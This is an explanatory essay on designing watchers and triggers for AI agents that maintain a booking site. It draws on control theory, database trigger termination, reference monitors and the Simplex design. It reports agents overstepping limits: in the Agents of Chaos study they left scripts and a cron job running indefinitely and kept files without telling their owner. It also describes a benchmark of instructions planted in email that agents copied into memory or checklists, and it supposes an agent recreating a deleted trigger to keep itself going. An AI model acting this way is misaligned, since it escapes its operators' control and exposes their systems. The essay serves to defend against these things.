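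Drexler can fairly reply that his claim is about the goals of intelligent systems, and a clock that starts a check every minute is not an intelligent system. He also does not accept that the collection as a whole would develop a goal of indefinite duration. He writes that it would be "essentially circular" to argue that a diffuse system would act to turn itself into a wilful agent in order to pursue Bostrom's intermediate aims. Such an argument assumes that the system already has the will it is supposed to acquire.

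So Drexler and the four-premise argument can both be right. An upkeep system needs a function that never ends, but it doesn't necessarily need an intelligent component whose goal never ends. This only helps if the endless function is simple enough for an unintelligent component to perform. Whether it is depends on the kind of deviation, in particular on how well one reading predicts the next, which control theory can describe exactly.

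### Three rules for when to look again

Control theory is the mathematics of keeping a machine or process near a desired condition by measuring and correcting it. A digital controller traditionally does both at a fixed rate, even when nothing has changed. To save computing time and network capacity, researchers looked for rules that would make a controller act only when necessary. They then had to work out what must happen between actions.

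Let x(t) be the state of the system at time t, expressed as one or more numbers that measure its distance from the target, so x(t) = 0 means the system is on target. At time t_k, the controller takes its k-th action: it reads x(t_k) and uses it to choose a command, such as a heater setting. It holds this command until its next action, at t_(k+1). Meanwhile the state changes, so the command is based on an increasingly outdated reading.

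Under **event-triggered control**, the next action comes at the first time t after t_k at which

|x(t_k) − x(t)| ≥ σ|x(t)|

The vertical bars mean size regardless of direction. The left side is the difference between the last reading and the present state. On the right, the designer chooses σ (sigma), a number between 0 and 1. A smaller σ gives closer control and more frequent actions. So the controller acts when the difference reaches the fraction σ of the present distance from the target.

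Suppose a room was 4 degrees below its target at the last action, and σ is 0.25. If the room warms up, the controller leaves the heater setting alone until the room is 3.2 degrees below the target. The last reading is then off by 0.8 degrees, which is a quarter of 3.2. If someone opens a window and the room gets colder, the controller acts when the room is about 5.3 degrees below the target.

Anta and Tabuada (2010), in *Exploiting isochrony in self-triggered control*, treat this inequality as one case of a wider family of rules and explain how such rules are derived. The designer first finds a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like the height of a ball above the bottom of a bowl. A command based on a fresh reading makes this quantity decrease fast enough. As the reading ages, the decrease may slow, and the rule triggers a new action before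 the decrease becomes slower than the designer allows.

This saves actions but not watching. The inequality contains x(t), the current state, so something equivalent to the booking site's watcher has to keep measuring the state to find out when the inequality holds. Anta and Tabuada say this takes dedicated hardware, because a shared processor might use up its time testing the condition. Zobiri, Meslem and Bidegaray-Fesquet (2019), in *Self-triggered stabilizing controllers for linear continuous-time systems*, complain that event-triggered control "only half-solves the problem". They add that the extra circuitry is often difficult or even impossible to build into existing equipment.

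A disturbance is any influence that the controller's model leaves out, such as the open window. Event-triggered control doesn't have to predict disturbances, because it measures their effects as they happen, but it does assume that they are mild enough for the next action to correct. Near the target, the right side of the inequality is almost zero, so the slightest disturbance sets off another action. In the worst case, such a rule can require infinitely many actions in a finite time, which engineers call Zeno behaviour. Proskurnikov and Mazo (2018), in *Lyapunov Event-triggered Stabilization with a Known Convergence Rate*, note that one earlier method could behave like this, and they design rules with a guaranteed minimum time between actions. Their proof applies to a system without disturbances.

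**Self-triggered control** replaces the continuous measurement with a prediction. The time of the next action is

t_(k+1) = t_k + τ(x(t_k))

where τ (tau) is a function that converts the last reading into a waiting time. *Greedy Synthesis of Event- and Self-Triggered Controls with Control Lyapunov-Barrier Function* (2023) points out that nothing has to take a reading or do any computing during the wait. The controller takes a reading, chooses a command, sets an alarm and stops, much like a responder that books its successor.

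For this to be safe, τ must never be longer than the time after which event-triggered control would have acted. Within that limit, Anta and Tabuada want τ to be as long as possible. They show that the safe waiting time in some systems scales with the state. If multiplying the state by a number λ (lambda) multiplies its rate of change by λ^(ξ+1), where ξ (xi) is a constant for that system, the same change multiplies the safe waiting time by λ^(−ξ). When ξ is 1, a system that is twice as far from its target needs attention after half the time. In a linear system ξ is 0, so distance doesn't affect the waiting time.

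Zobiri and colleagues instead compute each waiting time with a search. They choose a ceiling that falls steadily towards zero and require a quantity similar to a Lyapunov function to stay below it. After each action, this quantity typically falls for a while and then rises towards the ceiling. The controller uses its model to calculate when the two will meet and schedules its next action for that time. It first finds when the quantity will be lowest and starts the search there, because the quantity and the ceiling are equal at the present moment and a search starting now would return that moment as the answer.

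All of this assumes that the model includes everything that matters. In Zobiri and colleagues' model, changes in the state depend only on its present value and the controller's command, so the model can't account for an open window. If someone opens one just after the controller sets its alarm, the controller won't detect this until the alarm goes off. Zobiri and colleagues cite other methods that keep a system stable despite disturbances, but any such guarantee needs some limit on the disturbances, because without one the state could change by any amount during even the shortest wait. *Wireless Network Design for Control Systems* (2017), a survey, also raises the concern that losing or delaying one message may matter more in event-triggered and self-triggered control, because both send fewer messages than a fixed timetable would.

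**Periodic event-triggered control** is a compromise that needs neither a continuous sensor nor a forecast. The controller in *Periodic event-triggered control* (Heemels, Postoyan and colleagues, 2015) tests its condition at fixed intervals of length h, starting at time 0, and acts only if the condition holds at that moment. Actions are therefore always at least h apart, which rules out Zeno behaviour. A disturbance that begins just after a test can go unnoticed for almost the whole interval, so the designer has to assume that no disturbance can do unacceptable harm in that time plus the time needed for a correction. Most of the software watchers for the booking site work like this, including the alerting rule that tests disk usage at regular intervals.

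Products for AI agents have begun to use similar rules, generally without the proofs. Microsoft argues that people commonly use agents as if only the agent's actions changed the world. An agent waiting for concert tickets to go on sale may reload the page repeatedly, although this doesn't make the sale start sooner. In October 2025, Microsoft Research's *Tell me when* introduced SentinelStep, a workflow around the agent that varies the time between checks so that the agent can monitor something for hours or days.

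The documentation of Narrative, a data platform, shows how the choice of rule depends on whether the platform can track the job. When an agent starts a job on the platform itself, the platform tracks it and wakes the agent when it is done. The platform can't track work that runs elsewhere, so it can only offer the agent a pause between checks. The agent is waiting for work to finish in both cases, but in the second nothing else detects when it does.

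Claude chooses its own delay, as a self-triggered controller does, but uses judgment in place of τ. There is no proof that its waits are short enough, though they can't exceed one hour.

### How long the disk can wait

For the disk on the booking server, self-triggered control needs only simple arithmetic. Let F be the free space at the last reading, g the fastest rate at which the disk can fill, c the time a responder needs to clear space, and w the wait before the next look. To be safe, assume that the clearing frees no space until it is finished. If the responder starts right after the next look, the disk keeps filling for w + c hours altogether. The wait is therefore safe if

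g × (w + c) ≤ F, which means w ≤ F/g − c

If a disk has 60 GB free, usage grows by at most 2 GB an hour and clearing space takes 3 hours, the next check can wait 60/2 − 3 = 27 hours. In the worst case, 54 GB will fill up in that time, and the remaining 6 GB will last exactly the 3 hours needed to clear space. The disk can go unchecked for those 27 hours as long as something keeps track of the time.

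Each reading then sets the next wait. Suppose the disk has actually been filling at only 1 GB an hour. After 27 hours, 33 GB are free, so the next look can wait 13.5 hours. By then 19.5 GB are free, and the next wait is 6.75 hours. The waits keep halving, so the formula produces Zeno behaviour: the watcher would have to look infinitely many times before hour 54, when free space reaches 6 GB. A minimum wait of one hour prevents this, provided that the responder starts immediately whenever the formula gives less than an hour. In this example, the responder would start at the fifth look, after about 52 hours. Checking every five minutes would have taken more than 600 readings by then.

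The safe wait depends heavily on the fastest possible growth:

| Fastest possible growth | Longest safe wait with 60 GB free |
|---|---|
| 2 GB an hour | 27 hours |
| 5 GB an hour | 9 hours |
| 10 GB an hour | 3 hours |
| 20 GB an hour | None: the responder has to start now |
| 30 GB an hour | None: the disk may fill an hour before the responder finishes |

Growth of 20 GB an hour is plausible if, for example, a faulty update makes the server write a long error message for every request. No waiting time is safe at that rate. Even if a sensor read the disk every second, the responder would need all 60 GB of free space to absorb the growth while it worked. The operator has to change something else, such as the response time. A script that deletes files already marked as safe to delete might finish in six minutes, or 0.1 hours, which would allow a wait of 60/20 − 0.1 = 2.9 hours.

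Another remedy is to limit how fast the server writes its records. If the operating system caps total disk writes at 2 GB an hour, the safe wait goes back to 27 hours. That wait no longer depends on a forecast of the server's behaviour, but some error messages may go unrecorded.

Without such a limit, whether the wait is safe depends on the operator's estimate of g. Suppose the estimate is 2 GB an hour, but a new travel agency has started sending bookings and the disk is filling at 4 GB an hour. It will be full after 15 hours, 12 hours before the watcher's next check. If the watcher never waits more than 6 hours, the 60 GB of free space is enough for growth of up to about 6.7 GB an hour, more than three times the estimate, and the limit adds only a few readings.

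Readings can also reveal a bad estimate. Sedghi, Ijaz and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning in Event-Triggered Control*, describe methods that compare the actual times between a controller's messages with the times its model predicts, and use the results to decide when to learn a new model. The disk's watcher could use a much simpler method and notify a person that the estimate is too low if free space has fallen by more than 2 GB an hour since the last look. It can only discover this when it looks, so the maximum wait is still necessary. Sedghi and colleagues also warn that machine learning needs a lot of data and adds to the controller's computing load. A watcher that learned the disk's growth rate would be harder to check than one that used a line of arithmetic.

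### The certificate and the crash

The split design moves the watching for the booking site to a calendar for the certificate, a growth-rate model for the disk, and a sensor for the server.

A clock is enough to schedule the certificate's renewal, because its remaining validity falls by exactly one day per day. If a new certificate is valid for 90 days and renewal should start when 30 are left, the wait is 60 days, and nothing has to be estimated. The nightly cron check is therefore more than scheduling the renewal requires, but it uses almost no resources and also covers the case where someone has replaced the certificate with one that expires sooner.

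Something has to check for crashes. A server that answered perfectly at 2.59 may be dead at 3.00, so the watcher can't use the last check to work out how long it can safely wait before the next. The interval between checks has to be based on the response deadline. Suppose the site may be down for at most five minutes, a restart takes one minute, and the operator requires three unanswered checks in a row before restarting. The server may crash just after answering a check, so the third unanswered check may come almost three full intervals after the crash. Three intervals and the restart must fit into five minutes, so the checks can be at most 80 seconds apart.

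When a crash ends the server's process, a Unix-like operating system notifies the program that started the server, so the restart can begin almost immediately. But a server can also stop answering while its process keeps running. The operating system sends no notice in that case, so the site still needs the check every 80 seconds.

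## When a series of bounded runs becomes an open-ended process

Every responder on the booking site has limits on its time and permissions, but nothing so far limits how many responders may follow one another. If each run takes at most time b, then N runs take at most N × b. Without a limit on N, there is no limit on the total, however small b is. The effects of the runs also add up, so an agent that may change only one file per run can rewrite a whole program in a thousand runs.

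### The Ralph loop

In July 2025, the software engineer Geoffrey Huntley published a method for getting an AI agent to write a large program. He named it after Ralph Wiggum, a dim and cheerful boy in *The Simpsons*. Huntley (2025), in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, gives its purest form as one line of shell, the command language of Unix-like systems:

`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

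The colon is a command that always succeeds, so the loop never ends by itself. On each pass, the shell sends the text in PROMPT.md to the agent, waits for the agent to finish, and starts again.

Each run begins with an empty context window, the text a model can consider at once. Huntley assumes a window of about 170,000 tokens and finds that results get worse as it fills, so he asks for only one item of work per run, though he asks for ten in a later version of his prompt. The agent reads the specifications and a to-do list, picks the most important item, writes the code, tests it, updates the list and saves its changes. Each run is close to a bounded task, although the prompt sets no time limit.

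The series of runs produced a programming language called CURSED, which no single run could have come close to producing. According to *A Brief History of Ralph* (Dex, 2026), CURSED launched in September 2025 with a standard library and a compiler written in CURSED itself, following versions written in C, Rust and Zig.

The watcher in this design is simpler than a thermostat because it doesn't take a reading. It starts the next run whether or not there is any work left. A simple watcher therefore does nothing to limit how far a series of runs goes.

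Dex also recalls Huntley's description of "overbaking", in which a loop that runs for too long adds odd things to the program, such as support for post-quantum cryptography (encryption meant to withstand quantum computers). In one of his experiments, Dex spent about an hour preparing a document of coding standards, then started a loop telling the agent to make an existing program match it. Over six hours, the agent wrote a plan and worked through it. When Dex checked, the agent claimed to be finished, so he stopped the loop. If he hadn't checked, the shell would have started the agent again.

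Dex's team now runs loops like this once a night from cron. The series still has no end, but the team gets one small change to review each morning, which Dex prefers to none or fifty.

Huntley's loop also relies heavily on people to keep it on course. He watches the agent's output for recurring problems, changes the prompt, and often throws the to-do list away. When he wakes up to a program that no longer compiles, he decides whether to go back to an earlier version or try to fix the current one. He says the method needs a senior engineer to guide it, and that he would never use it on existing code.

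### Three conditions

A series of runs comes closer to a standing agent if runs read state that earlier runs wrote, choose their own next objective, and can create or change triggers. Removing each of these in turn shows what it contributes.

Suppose the shell restored the original folder before every run, so that no state carried over. Each run would start with the same specifications and an empty program and write much the same first piece, which the shell would then erase. The loop would keep costing money forever without making progress.

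Deleting the agent's notes does not remove everything that carries over from one run to the next. Huntley has deleted the to-do list several times, and each time he had the agent write a new one, using a different prompt that tells it to compare the code with the specifications. The code itself carries over, and so do the comments in which the agent explains why a test matters. Huntley asks for these comments because later runs won't have the reasoning in their context.

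In upkeep, this condition can be reduced but not removed. A responder on the booking site can start with an empty memory, but it finds the server as the last responder left it, and resetting the server would undo the repair. The operator can still restrict the notes, for instance to a restart count.

The agent sets the loop's objectives. It picks the next item, and Huntley also prompts it to record any bug it notices, even one unrelated to its current work. The list can therefore grow as fast as the agent shortens it. *Ralph*, a GitHub project based on Huntley's method, reruns the agent until every item in a requirements document is complete. If the agent can tick off items but not add them, the series has an achievement goal and can finish. The series could still run forever on one impossible item, so it also needs a maximum number of runs. On the booking site, the dispatcher sets each responder's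 task, so responders don't choose their own objectives.

Huntley's loop doesn't depend on the agent creating or changing triggers, because the shell restarts the agent unconditionally. A person can end the series by closing the terminal window. But if one run adds a cron job to continue the project every hour, closing the window ends only the loop. To stop the series, the operator also has to know about the cron job and remove it.

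A run can also change a trigger without changing its timing. The shell rereads PROMPT.md on every pass, so an agent that can write to this file can change the instructions for every later run.

### Short requests that left standing jobs behind

Huntley set up his endless loop on purpose, but agents have also set up endless jobs while carrying out small requests. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave OpenClaw agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and unrestricted shell access, and let them edit their own operating instructions. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to break the agents.

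Two agents seemed to be replying to each other without end, and their owner panicked and took one of them down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages. This false alarm led to a series of tests in which the researchers tried to produce a real loop with four requests from someone who did not own the agents.

Two of the requests ended on their own. An agent called Ash was asked to check its files until nothing had changed. It waited about three minutes, found them stable and stopped. Ash and another agent, Flux, were asked to compare their projects, and their conversation lasted about six minutes.

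The other two left something running. The researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into its wake-up checklist and to watch that file for signs of going stale. Ash started two background scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and reported that the setup was complete. Neither script had a stopping condition. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly named the problems, including wasted resources and scripts that would be hard to stop later. It offered to build a version that would scale better but left the existing scripts running.

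In the last test, Ash and Flux each had to answer the other's messages with a thought and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days. The agents began their own project, a protocol for coordinating with each other, and Flux created a cron job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

Token use over the nine days totaled about 60,000, less than OpenClaw estimates for a single wake-up with full conversation history. The expense was trivial, but the two scripts and the cron job were permanent changes to the owner's machines, and all three came from requests someone typed into a chat. In a separate test, two other agents agreed to remember all their conversations with a researcher who did not own them. Each kept a file that grew with every exchange, without telling the owner.

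Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist, not to measure how often they happen. Ash and Flux both ran on the same model, Kimi K2.5, and OpenClaw's timers were unreliable for part of the study. The agents could have used wake-ups and cron jobs to pursue long projects, but they rarely did so without explicit instructions, even after the researchers updated OpenClaw. Ash kept asking for detailed instructions although its owner had told it to act autonomously. The standing jobs therefore look more like careless engineering than attempts to keep going.

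### Instructions that outlast their author

State that passes from one run to the next can also carry an outsider's instructions. Xu, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark to measure this in *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026), with 12 personal-assistant scenarios and 101 attacks. In each attack, an outsider hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email, and has no further contact with the agent. In 35 attacks, the harm would come at once. The other 66 would cause harm only if the agent copied the instruction into a file that later runs read (the wake-up checklist in 30 attacks and long-term memory in 36).

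For these 66 attacks, the researchers started a fresh agent five times and recorded whether it acted on the file's contents. They scored the results with fixed rules because the hidden text might also have influenced a model used as a judge. The percentages below are out of all attacks of each kind.

| Model | Copied into the checklist | Acted on in the fifth later run | Copied into memory | Acted on in the fifth later run |
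|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 22.2% | 16.7% |
| GLM-5 | 40.0% | 33.3% | 25.0% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.0% | 50.0% | 47.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.3% | 70.0% | 66.7% | 41.7% |

The models differed greatly in how often they let an instruction into the checklist. Once it was there, they usually followed it, and were about as likely to do so in the fifth run as in the first. A time limit on each run would not have helped, since even a short run could do harm.

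The lack of any decline over five runs is less surprising given that, as Xu and colleagues explain, the file stays the same, so each fresh agent gets practically identical input. They also used the least random setting for every model. In months of ordinary use, the files would change and the results might too. Some of the percentages also represent very small counts; for example, 3.3% of the checklist attacks is one attack.

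The researchers tried three defences on three of the models. A general warning in the instructions stopped Claude Sonnet 4.6 from copying anything harmful into either file, but lowered its score on ordinary tasks by 9.3 percentage points. The same warning raised the success rate of attacks through memory on Qwen3 from 52.8% to 72.2%. Telling agents that they could edit or delete suspicious entries had no effect in later runs, because no agent did so. Marking the files as untrusted rarely changed how a later run behaved.

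All three defences reach the model as text alongside the attacker's planted text, so they depend on which text the model follows. Xu and colleagues conclude that the runtime, the software around the model, needs its own controls. A different runtime weakened the memory attacks but did not eliminate them.

### Drawing the arrows between triggers

Database researchers studied chains of triggers long before triggers were used to start AI agents. An active database applies rules of the form "when this event happens, if this condition holds, do that", and the action may itself be an event that sets off another rule. *Unrolling Cycle to Decide Trigger Termination* (Lee and Ling, 1999) describes one rule that raises an employee's salary whenever her allowance goes up, and another that raises the allowance of anyone in the accounts department whose salary goes up. Each rule finishes in an instant,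 but a single raise for someone in the accounts department starts a series of raises that never stops.

Baralis and Widom, in *An Algebraic Approach to Rule Analysis in Expert Database Systems* (1994), say that a set of rules is guaranteed to terminate if processing cannot continue forever, whatever the database contains and whatever change sets it off. Aiken, Widom and Hellerstein published a simple test for this in 1992. It uses a triggering graph, which has a point for each rule and an arrow from each rule to every rule that its action can set off. If no path along the arrows leads back to where it began, the rules terminate.

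The reason is that a chain that never returns to a rule can use each rule only once. With n rules, no chain can have more than n steps. Here are three rules for the booking site:

- Restart: when the site's settings change, restart the server.
- Test: when the server restarts, make a test booking.
- Report: when a test booking fails, notify a person.

The arrows run from Restart to Test and from Test to Report. No arrow leaves Report, so a change of settings can lead to at most three actions.

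Now suppose the operator replaces Report with a rule called Rollback, which restores the previous settings when a test booking fails. Restoring the settings changes them, so the graph gains an arrow from Rollback to Restart, which creates a cycle. If test bookings fail because the payment provider is down, changing the settings won't help, and the server may keep restarting all night.

A cycle in the graph can still end, though. If the operator has stored five earlier versions of the settings and each rollback uses one up, the cycle can repeat at most five times. The graph shows only that one rule can set off another, and leaves out the conditions that may stop a chain. The rules must terminate if the graph has no cycle, but they may or may not terminate if it has one.

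Some cycles of rules can never complete a single round. Lee and Ling give three rules that pass a number X from one to the next in a circle. One passes it on only if X is above 1, the next only if X is above 5, and the last only if X is below 1. No number is both above 5 and below 1, so X can never get all the way around. Another of their rules can trigger itself, but only a limited number of times. When a pair (X, Y) is inserted and X equals 1, the rule inserts (Y, 0). Inserting (1, 1) leads to (1, 0), which leads to (0, 0), where the rule stops because X is no longer 1.

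Lee and Ling detect such cases by writing out the conditions for going round a cycle k times, and those for going round it k + 1 times. If all the conditions can hold together for k rounds but not for k + 1, the cycle can repeat at most k times.

Drawing the arrows more carefully can also remove a cycle. Baralis and Widom describe the 1992 test as relying on a shallow comparison of what one rule does with what another checks for. In one of their examples, a bank has two rules. The first sets an account's interest rate to 0% if the balance is under 500 and the rate is above 0%. The second raises any rate between 1% and 2% to 2%. Both rules read and change interest rates, so a shallow comparison draws arrows in both directions. But the first rule can never trigger the second, because 0% is not between 1% and 2%, so the arrow from the first to the second can be removed.

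Lee and Ling note that whether a set of trigger rules will terminate is undecidable in general, which means that no procedure can answer the question correctly for all possible sets. Cycles are not always mistakes, however. Debray and Hickey point out in *Constraint-Based Termination Analysis for Cyclic Active Database Rules* that rules that repeat until some condition holds arise naturally in many situations. One example is restarting a server until it responds.

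Nobody can list in advance everything that a model will do, so the safe way to apply the test to an AI responder is to draw an arrow to every trigger that its permissions would let it set off. A responder that can only delete old log files gets few arrows. One with full shell access can write any file, send messages and create cron jobs, so it needs an arrow to every trigger in the system, including its own, and to triggers that don't exist yet. The graph then always contains a cycle, and the test can't rule out an endless chain of runs. Narrow permissions therefore make it possible to show that a chain will end, in addition to limiting the damage that one run can do.

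Even the best result, a graph without cycles, guarantees only that each chain ends. No rule sets off a clock or a date, so no arrow leads to one, and a cron job can still start a new chain every night for ten years. This is the right kind of guarantee for upkeep because monitoring continues, but each alarm leads to a finite amount of work.

### Limits on the whole series

Cloud companies mostly count the runs in a chain instead of trying to prove that the chain will end. In Lambda, Amazon's service for running small programs in response to events, a program can mistakenly send its result back to the queue that triggered it, which starts the program again. Lambda attaches a record to each message to track the chain, and after about 16 calls it blocks the next one and notifies the customer. It can follow a chain only through services that pass the record on.

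GitHub, where programmers store and share code, lets them attach workflows that start automatically when the code changes. If a workflow changes the code using the standard credential that GitHub gives it, the change does not start another workflow, so workflows cannot keep triggering new runs this way. Programmers who give a workflow a personal credential lose this protection, and some do so because they want one workflow to start another. GitHub also lets programmers set a workflow to start when another finishes, but at most three can follow the original in a chain.

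A count of links misses any series whose runs are connected through a file and a schedule. If a responder writes a note at noon and a scheduled run reads it at midnight, the platform counts two unrelated chains with one link each. It would likewise count every pass of Huntley's loop as a new chain. In the benchmark of Xu and colleagues, the instructions also passed from one run to a file, then from the file to a scheduled wake-up.

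A budget over the whole series does cover these cases, because every run draws on it, whatever started the run. Suppose each responder on the booking site is limited to $2 per run, and the operator expects at most 20 crashes, 8 disk clean-ups and 1 certificate renewal in a bad month. These 29 runs cost at most $58, so a monthly budget of $60 is enough. If a faulty trigger then starts a responder every five minutes, the money runs out after 30 runs at $2 each, or two and a half hours.

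For a project such as Dex's, an exhausted budget can end the series. On the booking site, it might leave the next crash unrepaired. The operator can exempt the short restart script from the budget, since it costs next to nothing, and have the system notify a person well before the money runs out. When the work has no end, a monthly budget can do little more than limit how fast the runs accumulate.

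When triggers expire, someone has to decide periodically whether each one is still needed. GitHub disables scheduled workflows in public repositories that have had no activity for 60 days. Claude Code deletes a session's repeating tasks after a set number of days. An expiry rule like these would eventually have ended the cron job that Flux created. Expiry suits triggers that agents create for short-lived purposes better than those that keep a site running, because an operator who forgets to extend the trigger that renews a site's certificate won't find out until browsers start showing warnings.

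The most direct safeguard is to stop responders from editing triggers. The schedule, the dispatcher's table and the standard prompts then belong to an account that responders can't write to. If a new trigger seems necessary, a responder can describe it in a message to a person. OpenClaw's design in the study by Shapira and colleagues was close to the opposite, since the agents could rewrite even the files that held their operating instructions.

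Protecting the schedule would not have stopped Ash's scripts, which ran in the background without one. The operator can stop such scripts by running each responder in a temporary environment and destroying that environment, along with every process still running in it, when the task ends.

These restrictions take away some useful behaviour. A responder that has just restarted the server may have good reason to check it again in ten minutes. The operator can build such checks into the dispatcher, but only the ones someone thought of beforehand.

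### Whether the services add up to an agent

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected in comments on Drexler's 2019 report that services might combine to act as one agent, even if no single service resembles one. Huntley's loop gives the objection some support. Each run is short, handles one or a few items, and starts with no memory of the previous run. Yet the series worked on one language for months and rewrote it twice, and someone who saw only the results would probably think a single programmer had worked on it throughout.

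Drexler's answer, which he restated in 2026, is that the tendencies of a whole system are not a will. The loop is also a poor counterexample to his model, because his claim was about services that nobody has given a long-term goal. Huntley's planning prompt states an "ULTIMATE GOAL", a complete compiler with a full standard library, and every planning run reads it. Much of the loop's persistence also came from Huntley, who started the planning runs and decided when to throw work away.

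In the overbaking that Dex describes, the series of runs seems to have drifted without correction. It added post-quantum cryptography to a novelty programming language. An agent with a firm goal would have had little reason to do that, and a service with firm bounds would have stopped before then, so the example fits neither picture very well.

Asking what happens when somebody removes part of a system is more useful than asking whether the system has a will. Kubernetes replaces any copy of the booking server that an operator deletes, but nobody takes this for a will to survive, because its controller cannot respond when an operator switches off the controller itself. But if an operator deleted a trigger and a capable responder recreated it after reading in its notes that the work must continue, the system would be protecting its own continuation, much as Bostrom's argument predicts. It would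 make little difference to the operator whether the goal was in one component or spread over several files.

The agents in *Agents of Chaos* did nothing like this without being told to. The benchmark of Xu and colleagues comes closer in one respect, because the planted instructions stayed in force although nobody responsible for the agent had chosen them, and no later run removed them even with permission. But those runs only repeated an instruction they found in a file. They did not show the ability to plan around obstacles, which would make Ngo's objection most serious. An operator who found the entry could end the series by deleting one line.

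## What simplicity in a watcher means and what it gains

Huntley's endless loop and the alerting rule for the booking site's disk each fit on one line. The rule can only send an alert, but the loop keeps restarting an agent that can run any command on the machine. Both watchers are simple in some sense, so whether a simple watcher is safe depends on what "simple" means.

### Five senses of "simple"

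A watcher can be simple in several ways. It may have little code. It may have few internal states, meaning the conditions it can be in between readings. It may have no parts trained on data, so that a person wrote all of its behaviour. It may take only fixed inputs, such as one number from one known place, rather than any text a stranger sends. Finally, it may have little authority, both in what it can do itself and in what it can start.

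Four possible watchers for the booking site show how these properties come apart:

| Watcher | Code | Internal states | Learned parts | Inputs | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk alert | One line | Recent readings | None | One number | Can send an alert |
| Cron line that starts a model with administrator access | One line | None | None in the timer | The time | Everything the model can do |
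| Trained filter that flags guests' emails about faults | Short | None between emails | Millions of learned numbers | Any text | Can set one flag |
| Kubernetes controller | Often over a thousand lines | Many | None | Records of the desired and actual state | Can create and delete servers |

A guest could probably write an email that fooled the filter, but the only result would be a wrong flag. The cron line is much harder to fool but much more dangerous. Its authority is also easy to overlook because the model's permissions are usually in a different file.

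The length of the code depends on what one counts. The operator has only one line to read for the disk alert, but Prometheus has to interpret that line, and Prometheus runs on an operating system with millions of lines of its own. A fault in either can stop the alert from working.

### What simplicity does about three dangers

A watcher may fail to act when it should, pursue a goal nobody wanted, or come under an attacker's control. Simplicity helps with each problem for a different reason.

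Against failure to act, it helps because an operator can check a simple watcher completely. The rule that restarts the booking server after three unanswered checks only has to remember a count of 0, 1 or 2. The server either answers a check or doesn't, so there are six cases:

| Count before the check | Server answers | Server doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Count becomes 0 | Count becomes 1 |
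| 1 | Count becomes 0 | Count becomes 2 |
| 2 | Count becomes 0 | Start the responder; count becomes 0 |

The table shows everything the rule can do. From any row, three consecutive unanswered checks are enough to reach the bottom right cell. This proves that the watcher can't let three pass without starting the responder. Testing all six cases takes a few minutes. Nobody can test every case for a model that reads guests' emails, because there are too many possible emails. The proof covers only the rule, however, and some faults at the site never show up as an unanswered check.

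A threshold rule, like a thermostat, can't plan, so it can't pursue an unwanted goal of its own or deceive anyone. A programmer could write a rule that behaved well only during tests, but someone reading the code could find the extra condition. A simple rule can still do harm. If an operator types the wrong folder into a clean-up rule, it will delete the wrong files every night. But the mistake will be the same each time, and the rule won't try to get around a correction.

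To subvert the watcher, an attacker needs some way to influence it. The disk alert reads one number. Someone who floods the site with requests can push that number up and so choose when a clean-up starts, but can't change what the clean-up does. In Xu and colleagues' benchmark, the planted instructions worked because the agents read text from outsiders, which can contain any instruction.

Simplicity gives much less protection against someone who can edit the watcher. Cron normally runs with administrator rights, so anyone who can change the system's timetable can run any command as administrator, however short cron's code is.

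### Anderson's reference monitor

More than fifty years ago, security researchers worked out what else such a component needs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the conclusions of an expert panel working for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances, or none, to share one computer and run their own programs on it. Its existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine but did not protect against a malicious user with a legitimate account who wrote a program to take over the operating system.

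The panel recommended a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use another program, a file or a device, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and the permitted operations (such as read or write) in the cells.

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that carries out these checks. It must be tamper-proof, because the checks are worthless if the programs they restrict can alter them. The system must always invoke it, because any program that can bypass it becomes part of the security apparatus, and someone has to protect and examine that program too. And it must be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody has grounds to certify that it works in every case.

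Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial system of the time, missed all three. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended this check while most of the operating system was running, including when the operating system handled input and output for a user. Even if the operating system is counted as the checking mechanism, it and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and several attempts to break into it had succeeded.

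Anderson had a low opinion of trying to establish a system's security by having specialists try to break into it. Every known team that had tried had succeeded, and he pointed out that if one had failed, the system's security would still have been unknown.

In the split design, the reference monitor is closer to the dispatcher than to the watcher, because the dispatcher decides what each responder may use. But all three requirements apply to both parts. Responders must be unable to edit the triggers or the permissions table. Every responder must start through the dispatcher, and every action it takes must pass a permission check. Ash's background scripts got around a similar requirement by running on after the task that created them had ended. An operator who enforces these requirements also gets a dependable off switch, because no new task can begin once the watcher and dispatcher stop.

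The reference monitor depends on correct identification of users, a secure building, secure communication lines and working hardware. It also can't detect a "trap door", a hidden way in that one of its own developers has added. To guard against this, the panel proposed collecting the security functions in a few modules and having people with security clearance write them in a secure environment. A hotel chain is unlikely to do that, so it can trust its small watcher only as far as it trusts the software updates the watcher receives.

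### The Simplex architecture

A reference monitor can allow or refuse an action, but in some systems a refusal isn't enough because something has to keep acting. Lui Sha's "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001) describes a design for such cases, the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, summarizes the design as combining two algorithms to keep the safety of one and gain the features of the other. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides based on Sha's, shows three parts: a complex subsystem that performs better but is less reliable, a simple, highly reliable fallback that performs less well, and a safety check that switches between them.

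For example, suppose a new, complicated program sorts a list. A short check then tests whether the result is in order and has the same items as the original. If the check fails, or the program takes too long, the system uses bubble sort, which is slow but simple enough to prove correct. The final list is therefore correct whatever the new program does.

With a moving machine, the check can't wait for the result, because by then a bad command may already have caused a crash. The designer therefore works out a recovery region, which is the set of all states from which the simple controller can still keep the machine within its limits. The complex controller may stay in charge only if even its worst possible command is certain to leave the machine in that region at the next check.

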